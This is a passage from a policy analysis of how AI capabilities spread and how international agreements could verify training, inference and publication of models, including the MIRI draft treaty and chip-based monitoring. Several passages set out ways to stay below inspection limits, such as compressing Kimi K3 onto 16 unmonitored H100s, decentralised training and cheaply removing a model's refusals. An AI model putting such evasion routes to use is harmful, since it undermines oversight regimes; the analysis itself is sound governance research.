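Publishing weights is the quickest way to spread a capability, but capabilities would spread without it. Training gets cheaper every year, so many more developers will soon be able to build a model that only one or two companies can afford today. This makes it very hard for any agreement to keep a particular capability scarce. This spread is a weaker objection to verifying the largest training runs, because new capabilities usually appear in those runs first.

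### Why large developers stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model the process as follows. A developer spends i dollars on computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations b the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance p those operations achieve:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

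Both functions improve with time. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 to $5.

When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). If efficiency improves tenfold, a model that used to cost $100 million costs $10 million, so smaller companies can build it. But a company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $1 billion before.

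The biggest spenders therefore reach each new capability first. Mid-sized companies follow, and eventually individuals, but by then the leaders have reached newer capabilities. Leaders can widen the gap by raising their budgets or keeping their best algorithms secret. The gap narrows when performance reaches a ceiling. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and improvements since then have made little practical difference. Some dangerous capabilities may have a ceiling too, since a better model adds little once an existing one can give complete and correct instructions for making a pathogen.

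The basic version of the model assumes that developers can use only the AI systems they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop this assumption, because customers can rent access to a system, spies can steal it, and its developer can publish it. Publication can't be undone, and it lets everyone else use the system without paying to train it.

### Projections of falling cost

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates the size of the access effect. It assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. Over five years, computing power per dollar would rise about 5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 140-fold. Together, these gains would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of more than 700, which Scharre rounds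 to 1,000. If a frontier model cost $1.5 billion to train in 2026, an equally capable one would cost $30 million by 2029 and $2 million by 2031.

Cheaper training also makes publication more likely, because it increases the chance that someone who can afford to train the model is willing to give it away. Scharre notes that an open equivalent of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took 35 months to appear. Open equivalents of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 took 14 months and seven months respectively.

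Most of the projected fall in cost comes from algorithms, so export controls on chips would only delay it. Scharre estimated that developers cut off from new chips would reach each level of capability two to three years after the frontier. Chinese developers have trailed US ones by only about seven months on average, but this is not a fair test of the projection, which assumed perfectly effective controls and left out distillation. Chinese companies had already bought about 100,000 slightly weakened Nvidia chips before the US government banned those too, and some companies probably also learned from US models by distillation.

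### How fast the compute requirement falls

For an agreement based on a compute threshold, the price of chips matters less than the number of operations a capability requires. This number falls by a factor of g each year, and estimates of g differ enormously.

At the low end, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, collects three estimates of about 3 to 4. One of them comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the falling price of using open-weight models and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate measures how efficiently models run, so it is only indirect evidence about training efficiency.

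Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for g, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. This is the most useful current figure because it tries to include post-training, which most estimates capture poorly. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches about 60 by giving some capability levels more weight than others, but its median is 16. MIRI favours stopping the development of more capable AI, and a high g makes the need to act look more urgent.

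The range is so wide partly because developers rarely disclose their training compute. A common method is to pick a level of capability and look for later models that reach it with less compute, but this often leaves only a handful of models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of such comparisons could suggest a yearly improvement of 5¹² times, or about 240 million times. Epoch AI explains that this number comes from comparing just Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out a month later and did about as well with a fifth of the compute.

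Researchers also disagree about what g measures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gain up to 2023 came from two changes that help large runs much more than small ones, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If newer methods behave the same way, a ceiling on training compute would also slow efficiency gains. But the experiments used far less compute than real training runs, and Epoch AI points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains much of that improvement, and a ceiling on compute might do little to slow work on data.

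### How long a threshold holds

The value of g determines how long a compute threshold can keep a capability out of reach. Suppose the first model with a dangerous capability takes C FLOP to train, and an agreement bans unapproved runs above T FLOP. After t years, the same capability takes C/gᵗ FLOP. Developers can train for it without crossing the threshold once C/gᵗ = T, which happens after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g) years.

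Suppose, only for illustration, that C is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and T is 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold. This value of C is plausible for a very large run in 2026, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP and their compute was growing about fivefold a year. The capability initially needs 50 times as much compute as the threshold allows. If g is 3, the threshold holds for ln(50)/ln(3) ≈ 3.6 years, or 43 months.

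| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Months the threshold holds | Months if followers start with a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 28 |
| 3 | 43 | 18 |
| 6 | 26 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 50 | 12 | 5 |
| 60 | 11 | 5 |

The last column is included because the formula assumes that the first developer used no more compute than necessary, whereas followers often need far less almost immediately. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the compute, possibly helped by distillation. If followers can start with a tenth of the compute, the threshold holds for only 8 months at Epoch AI's best guess for g.

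Suppose someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model four to seven months after the first one, in line with most estimates of the lag. The protection ends on that day, sooner than any figure in the middle column, and g would have to be about 800 for falling compute requirements alone to end it within seven months. Falling compute requirements end the protection as quickly as publication does only with a tenfold saving and a very high g. In most of these cases, the date of publication matters far more than the exact value of g.

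### Universal limits and partial agreements

A developer can release such a model after four to seven months only if it is free to train one. Under a universal limit, every developer able to train near the frontier is bound by the same limit, so nobody can publish a model above it. Downloads can then bring every state up to the limit but not past it.

Under a partial agreement, an outsider can train a model above the ceiling and publish it, and every signatory can then download it without breaking the agreement. Capability might spread this way more slowly than today's lag suggests, though, because outsiders who had caught up with the signatories would have no stronger model to distil. Capability can spread similarly under a universal agreement if the agreement allows approved training runs above the ceiling and lets developers publish the resulting models.

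Even a universal limit doesn't hold capability constant if it caps only compute. In the illustration with g = 3, after 43 months a run of 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve what used to take 5 × 10²⁶. Signatories could lower the threshold every year to compensate, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller runs. Once that capability takes only 10²³ FLOP, 400 H100 chips could train a model with it in about a week. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP would delay the capability by another 50 months if g is 3, but only 24 if g is 10.

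In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and they might notice if leading ones disappeared into a secret programme, since few people can advance the frontier. These checks would intrude on scientific work far more than counting chips does, and they would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

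Barnett would also set the ceiling low enough that nobody trains a dangerous model in the first place, even for approved use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so controlling its use means watching far smaller clusters. A state also cannot prove that it has deleted a model, because training leaves many copies on different machines and the weights of even the best open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

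Finally, a universal agreement can become partial without anyone leaving it. As training gets cheaper, developers in more countries can build near-frontier models, and those countries must also join for the agreement to stay universal. Barnett thinks that the United States and China could currently make an agreement and bring in their allies, but that this will get harder if AI development spreads or fewer countries side with either power.

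### Fixed capabilities and the adaptation period

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes policies aimed at a fixed capability from policies aimed at the frontier. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack an electricity grid, may be extremely expensive to develop at first, but it gets cheaper every year. The frontier moves, and reaching it keeps getting more expensive. Toner thinks governments can realistically track the frontier but can't keep a fixed capability away from terrorists indefinitely.

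Toner illustrates this by imagining that a nuclear weapon required less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that real nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, and even so they took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Chips provide a similar bottleneck for very large training runs, but not for running a model that anyone can download.

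Toner instead proposes preparing during the adaptation period, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. To defend against hacking, governments could help operators of power and water systems improve their security, and could get AI-based defences into common software before attackers have equally good models. For biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Toner offers these as examples of the scale of effort required, not as expert recommendations.

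In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which systems developers build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommend complementing it with adaptation, meaning reducing the harm expected from a given level of spread.

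Toner still supports modest efforts to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, such as keeping new models closed for a while, because they lengthen the adaptation period. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start preparing before a capability exists.

### The case for verifying only the frontier

If governments can't stop existing capabilities from spreading, inspectors could concentrate on the few training runs that might produce new ones. The main argument for this is that most dangerous capabilities will appear first in general-purpose models trained by the biggest spenders, as Pilz and colleagues expect. Inspectors who watch those developers can warn everyone else about capabilities that will soon be widely available. Governments that fear a rival is secretly ahead also care mainly about the frontier.

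The frontier is also easier to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the organisation's scientific advisers, notes that inspectors can measure compute and that only a few companies have enough to train leading models. Toner says chip controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Toner is also pessimistic about using controls built into chips against terrorists, but thinks they could help verify agreements between the United States and China, with much more technical work.

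Monitoring training also covers models that a company uses internally without releasing them. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that rules focused on deployment could miss some of the most serious risks because they may not cover these models. For example, a company could use an unreleased model to automate AI research and quickly develop a much more dangerous one. Barnett counts a model that could be used this way as dangerous even if it couldn't cause a catastrophe directly.

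Defenders of this approach can also answer the argument from open weights by pointing out that the best near-frontier open-weight models now take large training runs. If Kimi K3 took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as its published details suggest, its training would have occupied the equivalent of 6,500 H100 chips for twelve weeks. Satellites might miss a cluster of that size, but inspectors who track chips from the factory would have a reasonable chance of finding it. Under a universal limit, they could stop the run before it produced any weights to publish.

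This answer is strong when the aim is to delay new capabilities or reassure rivals, but it doesn't help with models that developers have already published. It also depends on inspectors covering the developers who publish weights as well as the few at the frontier.

### Developers who train below the threshold

The largest training runs now use considerably more compute than the runs behind open-weight models. If the largest run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a rule covering runs within a factor of ten of it would start at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3 would probably fall below that threshold, although it was only a few months behind the frontier when it came out. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover Kimi K3, but also many models that are far behind the frontier.

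Regulators could keep a threshold fixed as technology improves, an option Scharre considers for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Scharre expects frontier runs to reach about 10²⁸ FLOP by the late 2020s. Developers limited to 10²⁶ FLOP would then need about five more years of algorithmic improvements to match them. A fixed threshold therefore protects for longer against later, more powerful models than against the first ones to cross it.

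A fixed threshold is probably best for the frontier-only approach. Raising it would exempt the developers who publish near-frontier weights, and lowering it would eventually bring in small laboratories and universities. However, a fixed threshold would require more inspections every year, as ordinary training runs grow past it.

Kembery's Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), argues that rules based on large amounts of compute could fail for several reasons at once. It uses the acronym SHADOW for small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models. Hidden models include those that legally fall below a threshold, those that exceed it but go unreported, and those trained in another jurisdiction.

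Decentralised training could hide even a large training run by splitting it among many small clusters. Kembery considered this a minor concern in 2024, when one marketplace for shared computing offered 85 suitable chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Barnett takes it more seriously in 2026 because frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods. An agreement could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled developer might evade the traffic checks.

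### Models that improve after publication

Inspectors also can't assume that a published model will stay only as capable as it was at release. Users can give it better instructions, connect it to software tools, or fine-tune it with methods that nobody knew when the developer trained it. Kembery calls these techniques "capability keys" and cites an estimate that they can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at under 1% of the cost. For example, the s1 experiment nearly doubled the mathematics score of an already published Qwen model.

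For this reason, Kembery prefers the term "high-water mark" to "frontier". Older models below the mark stay available, and a new technique could make many of them dangerous at once. Toner accepts that this could happen with hacking, and that it would leave defenders little time to prepare.

In the illustration, an improvement equivalent to ten times more compute saves ln(10)/ln(g) years of waiting, which is about 25 months if g is 3 and 12 months if g is 10. Epoch AI's best guess for g already includes gains from post-training, so anyone who uses it should avoid counting the same improvement twice. For inspectors, it matters more that the improvement needs no new large training run. Everyone who downloaded the weights can apply it, and monitoring such runs will not reveal who has.

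A government deciding whether a developer may publish a model would therefore have to judge how capable the model could become. It could require a safety margin, so that the model would still be acceptable after, say, a tenfold improvement. A wide margin would block many useful releases, while a narrow one might fail as soon as someone found a better technique. But fine-tuning alone probably can't bring an old model up to the frontier, since small models in the distillation experiments often gained little from much stronger teachers.

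### Whether defenders have enough time

The frontier-only approach relies on defences being ready before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Some software fixes take days, but rebuilding the control systems of a power grid can take years. If the lag is four to seven months, defenders can finish only some of this work in time. Toner acknowledges that the adaptation period may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

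Verification could give defenders an earlier start. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and an open-weight model could take over the same simulated network about three and a half months after the announcement. If inspectors had told defenders about Mythos Preview when Anthropic began using it, defenders would have had about five months to prepare. The extra six weeks would have helped them find and fix software flaws, but would have been far too short a time to replace old equipment.

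Some researchers expect frontier models to provide the defence against misuse of open-weight ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks closed models will be so far ahead by 2028 that governments could use them to detect and stop a terrorist group working with an open-weight model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, quotes this view and disagrees. It argues that such a defence would require worldwide surveillance of AI users, which no country could impose alone, and that early biological risks had arrived before any AI powerful enough to contain them.

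Closed models have advanced a lot since February, particularly in hacking, which makes part of Kokotajlo's forecast more plausible. But a better model helps only if people let it inspect their systems and then install the fixes it suggests. Some attacks are also easier to carry out than to stop, however good the defender's model is. Pilz and colleagues give the example of someone using a model to design a toxic agent for which even a somewhat better model might not find a cure. They recommend that governments prepare ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities early, which again raises the problem of controlling a fixed capability.

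### Harms that need no frontier model

Some dangerous models may never come near the frontier. Pilz and colleagues mention specialised programs that could predict how a virus interacts with its host, which might help someone design a weapon. They note that AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which a single H100 chip could do in about three days. That amount is a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the threshold for biological models in the revoked US executive order.

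Inspectors could not find such a run by counting chips, and a limit low enough to cover it would also cover a large share of ordinary scientific computing. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling other things an attacker would need, for example by restricting laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These controls work equally well whether the attacker trained a model, downloaded one or used none.

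## How proposed verification schemes treat models that are already released

The main verification proposals focus on preventing new models, but some of their rules would also affect what people do with models that are already released. Nobody can take back a published model, but inspectors could monitor the larger computers that run it, and an agreement could limit how much further anyone trains it. Running a single copy of Kimi K3 takes enough hardware to fall under the strictest of these rules, while smaller open-weight models run on home computers that inspectors would not monitor.

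### Four designs compared

Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can split training among many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. States could not verify rules on both training and running models in data centres if an agreement took effect today, but Harack and colleagues expect that a few years of serious effort would make this possible, even under these assumptions. States would have to install purpose-built verification hardware and set up a data centre that both sides had checked, where software could test one side's records without revealing them to the other.

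Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

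*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through three example goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and proving that a test result comes from the model its owner says it does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty from MIRI, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

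| Design | What inspectors verify | Smallest activity covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on training and running models in data centres | Small data centres as well as large ones | Detailed rules for mobile devices, especially weapons |
| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code in large-scale training and use | Thousands of high-end chips working for several months | Smaller training runs and most small-scale use of frontier models |
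| Scher and Thiergart | Chip locations, absence of large training runs, authenticity of tests | Not fixed; possibly clusters of 5,000 chips or fewer | Consumer hardware; post-training and inference get less attention |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | Training, chip use and AI research | Training above 10²² FLOP; clusters larger than 16 H100 chips | Use of models that are already public |

Scher and Thiergart explain that what inspectors need to monitor depends on which models people can already download. If the only way to get a dangerous model is to pre-train one, inspectors can concentrate on big clusters. If people can download a model that is generally capable but lacks some dangerous skill, the risk comes from fine-tuning, which takes fewer chips than pre-training. If they can download a model that is already dangerous, inspectors may have to monitor inference, which can take even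 fewer.

Distillation gets less attention. Harack and colleagues class "data-centric distillation" as an open-ended challenge for testing models. Baker and colleagues propose that developers confidentially declare their training data, which software could then search for bulk transcripts from another company's model. But their scheme covers only training runs on thousands of chips, and a few hundred chips are enough to distil a model on the scale Anthropic has reported.

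### Limits on improving a released model

The MIRI draft is the only one of the four that sets a separate limit for old models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and expect many of them to be public when an agreement takes effect. They think governments cannot feasibly stop people from using these models, but can stop them from making large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, and bans it above a lower compute threshold than the one for training new models.

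| Size of the training run | New model | Model from before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, the developer must first show the coalition's technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

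These limits would catch much of the distillation that current laws miss. For example, a developer would need approval to train a student model the size of Kimi K2 on 400 billion tokens of Claude's output, which takes about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would see the transcripts among the training data. Training the same student on all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the draft allows for an existing model.

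Developers could still make smaller changes without reporting them. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, so a developer could train it on 16 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. If each of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared for its distilled models were 10,000 tokens long, training Kimi K3 on all of them would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the developer would not have to report it. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than that.

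The limit on old models is also harder to enforce than the limit on new ones. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to stay outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secretly training a forbidden new model impractical. At that rate, it would reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for old models, in about ten weeks. It also has enough memory to train a model with 32 billion weights, which typically takes around 500 GB of the 1,280 GB available. A laboratory could therefore exceed the limit for an old model of that size within three months without using a monitored site.

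Two further gaps would be easier to close in negotiation. The draft applies its limit to each run separately, with no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. It also counts only computation that changes a model's weights, so the computation used to generate training examples with a teacher model seems to be excluded, whereas the European Union counts it.

Better prompts and software tools don't change the weights, so the draft doesn't limit them. The technical body would track such improvements and could lower the training limits in response. Lower limits would slow the arrival of new models but wouldn't affect an old model that people had learned to use better.

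Other proposals would move the largest training runs into a shared institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one that would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another would have a multinational consortium train all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under either plan, only the shared institution could have trained Kimi K3, which used an estimated 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither plan would affect the copies that people already have.

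### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

How easily inspectors could notice someone running Kimi K3 depends mainly on how many chips the model needs. NVIDIA lists its 2.8 trillion weights as stored in a four-bit format. The weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes (TB) at four bits each, but the format also stores scaling factors, and some parts of a model usually keep higher precision. The cloud company Spheron puts the published file at 1.56 TB. The chips' memory has to hold the whole file for the model to run at a practical speed. Each token uses only 104 billion weights, but different tokens use different parts of the network.

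Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more chips, but that figure is for companies serving many customers. Moonshot has published no minimum, according to Northflank, which helps companies host models. On the day the weights came out, the chipmaker AMD (2026) validated a setup with eight of its MI355X chips, which fit in one server.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 20 would be just enough to hold the weights. Since H100 servers usually have eight chips and the model also needs working memory, a realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 chips. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, those chips would cost about $750,000. According to Scher and Thiergart, a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, so 24 of them would draw about 29 kilowatts, roughly as much as 26 American homes.

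The MIRI draft limits unmonitored clusters by memory as well as computing speed, and the memory limit is 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. One copy of Kimi K3 needs more than that, so anyone with enough chips to run it would have to keep them in a declared facility, where inspectors could check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. The owner could still run Kimi K3 there, since the draft explicitly permits running old models.

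An owner who wanted to avoid inspection could compress the model. At three bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.05 TB and fit on 16 H100s with some memory to spare. Compression would reduce the model's quality by an amount that depends on the task. Scher and colleagues mention a limit of eight H100s as a possible revision. That limit would prevent this but would be harder to enforce, since they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

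Running a thousand separate copies of Kimi K3 would take 8,000 MI355X chips or 24,000 H100s, and the H100s would draw about 29 megawatts. Satellite images reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, so they would probably reveal one that held these H100s, but they would not show that it was running Kimi K3.

But an operator doesn't need a separate copy for each task, because one copy can work on many requests at once. Kimi K3 needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations to generate a token, two for each active weight. Ten thousand AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second would therefore need about 10¹⁷ operations per second, which 260 H100s could supply at the speed assumed earlier for training. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text. At a tenth of that speed, the operator would need 2,600 H100s drawing about 3 megawatts, and a data centre of that size is too small for satellites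 to pick out reliably.

Smaller models are much harder to notice. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 GB at four bits per weight, about a hundredth as much as Kimi K3, and fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Scher and Thiergart think controlling all such hardware is probably infeasible. Scher and colleagues say monitoring people's home computers would be wrong even if it worked.

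### Checking how people run models

Baker and colleagues would verify large-scale inference in much the same way as training. The operator of a data centre declares which models it runs and their inputs and outputs. Inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. They also compare the declared work with the total work the chips could have done, using measurements such as power consumption. If thousands of chip-hours are missing from the declarations, the operator has to explain them.

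Published weights make part of verification easier. With a closed model, the developer will not give a foreign inspector the weights, so the checks need elaborate security. With Kimi K3, inspectors can download the same weights and rerun the declared requests themselves, although the users' data would still need protection. If the operator has fine-tuned the model, the results won't match, and the inspectors can demand the altered weights.

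The same scheme covers little of what ordinary users do with a downloaded model, because it applies only to organisations that control thousands of chips. If 5,000 companies each run Kimi K3 on one server, they use 40,000 chips between them, but none is large enough to be covered, and neither is a criminal group with one server. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblowers are unlikely to expose small-scale use, since so few people need to know about it, and that such use could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

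Chips with built-in controls could in theory cover smaller users. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which nearly all AI chips would run only approved models, and estimate that it would take two to six years to develop. They say it might be feasible, though very difficult, if a model needed more than 64 advanced chips to run. However, Kimi K3 needs only eight. Older chips without the controls would also keep working, so inspectors would first have to find and refit them.

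Scher and Thiergart find another measure especially promising. Inspectors could limit how fast data moves in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips while leaving the connections inside the group fast. The chips could then answer users' requests but could not join an efficient training run spread over thousands of chips. For published models, this would allow ordinary use but block large-scale retraining. It would be less effective against fine-tuning. If 16 H100s can perform 10²³ FLOP in ten weeks, 128 can do so in about nine days without any outside connection.

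Inspectors with evidence of a hidden server could use the MIRI draft's challenge inspections. Once the coalition's governing council approves an inspection, the host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. This works fairly well for chips, which are hard to move unseen. But the operator can erase a downloaded model in minutes and later get it back from any of the thousands of people who have a copy. The inspectors would then find the chips but have to infer what had run on them.

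Scher and colleagues put less effort into checking inference partly because they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence. They accept that if anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, an agreement would also have to control inference, with more invasive inspections. Open-weight models have since learned to build working attacks on current browsers. This falls well short of the catastrophe the draft agreement is meant to prevent, so its focus on training still makes sense. An agreement meant to keep hacking tools from states that lack them would miss the main problem if it had the same focus.

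### Guarding weights and outputs

Monitoring every use of a model is possible only if someone knows where all the copies are. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the most promising approach is to keep the weights inside a few secure data centres. Inspectors would check who can enter the buildings, what data leaves them, and whether the owner's government could secretly take a copy. Developers could also encrypt the weights so that only particular chips can read them. Getting this right would take one to five years, and protection against the most capable states could take longer.

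Another, more speculative idea is to split a model so that a monitored centre has to compute one essential layer each time the model runs. Users could run the rest anywhere, and the centre's operators would still know about every use.

All of these measures depend on keeping at least part of the weights secret, so publishing a model's weights permanently defeats them for that model. They remain useful for closed frontier models, where they stop a state from stealing a new model. Scher and Thiergart describe this security as possibly the only chance to monitor inference, which is a strong reason to set it up before a dangerous model exists.

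Others can copy some of a model's capability from its answers, even if its weights are perfectly guarded. The provider holds the records that would show this. Baker and colleagues would have operators declare their models' inputs and outputs, so an inspector at the provider's data centre could look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, as Anthropic already does. The MIRI draft suggests the blunter option of banning countries outside the agreement from using members' models over the internet. Resellers who open accounts under false names would weaken such a ban, as they already weaken Anthropic's restrictions on China.

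A developer can run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 privately, without an account, and record as many answers as the hardware allows to train a new model. The developer also gets the complete reasoning and the probability of every token, which closed developers hide, so the new model can learn more from each example. Inspectors would have no provider's records to examine, though they might notice the new model's training run if it were large enough to need approval.

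### Checking publication

Publication is the easiest of these activities to detect, because a developer who wants people to use a model has to tell them where to find it. Inspectors can download the file and, if they have kept a copy from a monitored training run, compare the two to confirm that the developer released the version it had submitted for testing. Harack and colleagues list a model registry and a way to confirm a model's digital fingerprint among possible mechanisms, and either could support this check.

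Inspectors would detect a release of model weights too late to prevent it. Arms inspectors usually hope to discover a violation early enough to stop it, for example when a state has begun enriching uranium but has not built a bomb. Uploading weights takes only hours, and if the upload were anonymous, inspectors would also not know whether the developer, a disloyal employee or a thief was responsible. The parties to an agreement could punish those responsible, but they could not undo the release.

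A rule on publication would therefore have to apply before release, by requiring tests or permission. Current proposals do little to provide such a rule. None of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles forbids developers to publish the weights of a model trained within the limits. The draft tries to set those limits low enough that no permitted model is dangerous, which would make such a ban less necessary. MIRI also recommends, as a step governments could take now, that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and for testing them for biological and similar risks.

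Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to test a frontier model for its effect on access to weapons of mass destruction before large-scale deployment, which they define by the number of chips in use. Uploading a model uses almost no computation, so a developer could publish an untested one without breaking this rule, even if millions of people then downloaded it. Negotiators could fix this by counting publication as large-scale deployment, regardless of the hardware involved.

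### Which uses would remain visible

The table shows how the estimates above apply to several uses of a downloaded model, assuming that the country takes part in an agreement and that inspectors have tracked most of its chips.

| Use | Hardware | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-billion-weight model for one person | One gaming graphics card | Almost nothing |
| Kimi K3, compressed to three bits per weight | 16 H100s | Intelligence or an informer |
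| One copy of Kimi K3 as published | 8 MI355X chips or about 24 H100s | Chip tracking under the MIRI draft's limit |
| 10,000 agents using Kimi K3 | About 2,600 H100s | Chip tracking, and checks on large-scale use if they run for months |
| 1,000 separate copies of Kimi K3 | About 24,000 H100s | The same checks, and satellite images |

Deployment verification is therefore most useful against projects that need a lot of AI labour. A government that wanted thousands of agents to automate its AI research, or to run a huge propaganda campaign, would need a data centre that inspectors could find and ask about. This matters for agreements about frontier AI, because automated research could let a state catch up or pull ahead without an unusually large training run.

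Monitoring declared data centres is much less useful against harms that need little computing. Each of GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks took about $1,000 of computing, and someone seeking a model's help with a pathogen might need only a few conversations. Neither would stand out in a declared data centre, let alone on a private server.

Inspectors will also be able to see less as small models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If that continues, most of the abilities that required a server running Kimi K3 in July 2026 will be available on a gaming computer by the middle of 2027. The pattern comes from general benchmarks, and small models may take longer to match Kimi K3 at long, complicated tasks such as taking over a network. Until they do, anyone using Kimi K3 for such tasks will need a large server, which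 gives inspectors some chance of noticing them.

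## Release decisions and the rules that shape them

The lag between closed and open-weight models depends partly on what developers can build and partly on what they choose to publish. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek announced rules under which it might withhold its strongest models. The rules call for judging a new model largely by comparing it with models that are already public, a comparison OpenAI also made before it published open weights in 2025. A serious weakness of this approach is that each release makes the next one easier to justify.

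### Companies that delayed or withheld weights

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July, along with tools for running the model efficiently (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Those eleven days are a small part of the 95-day lag that Raschka measured for this model. Moonshot probably needed the rest of that time to build the model, unless it had finished long before the announcement.

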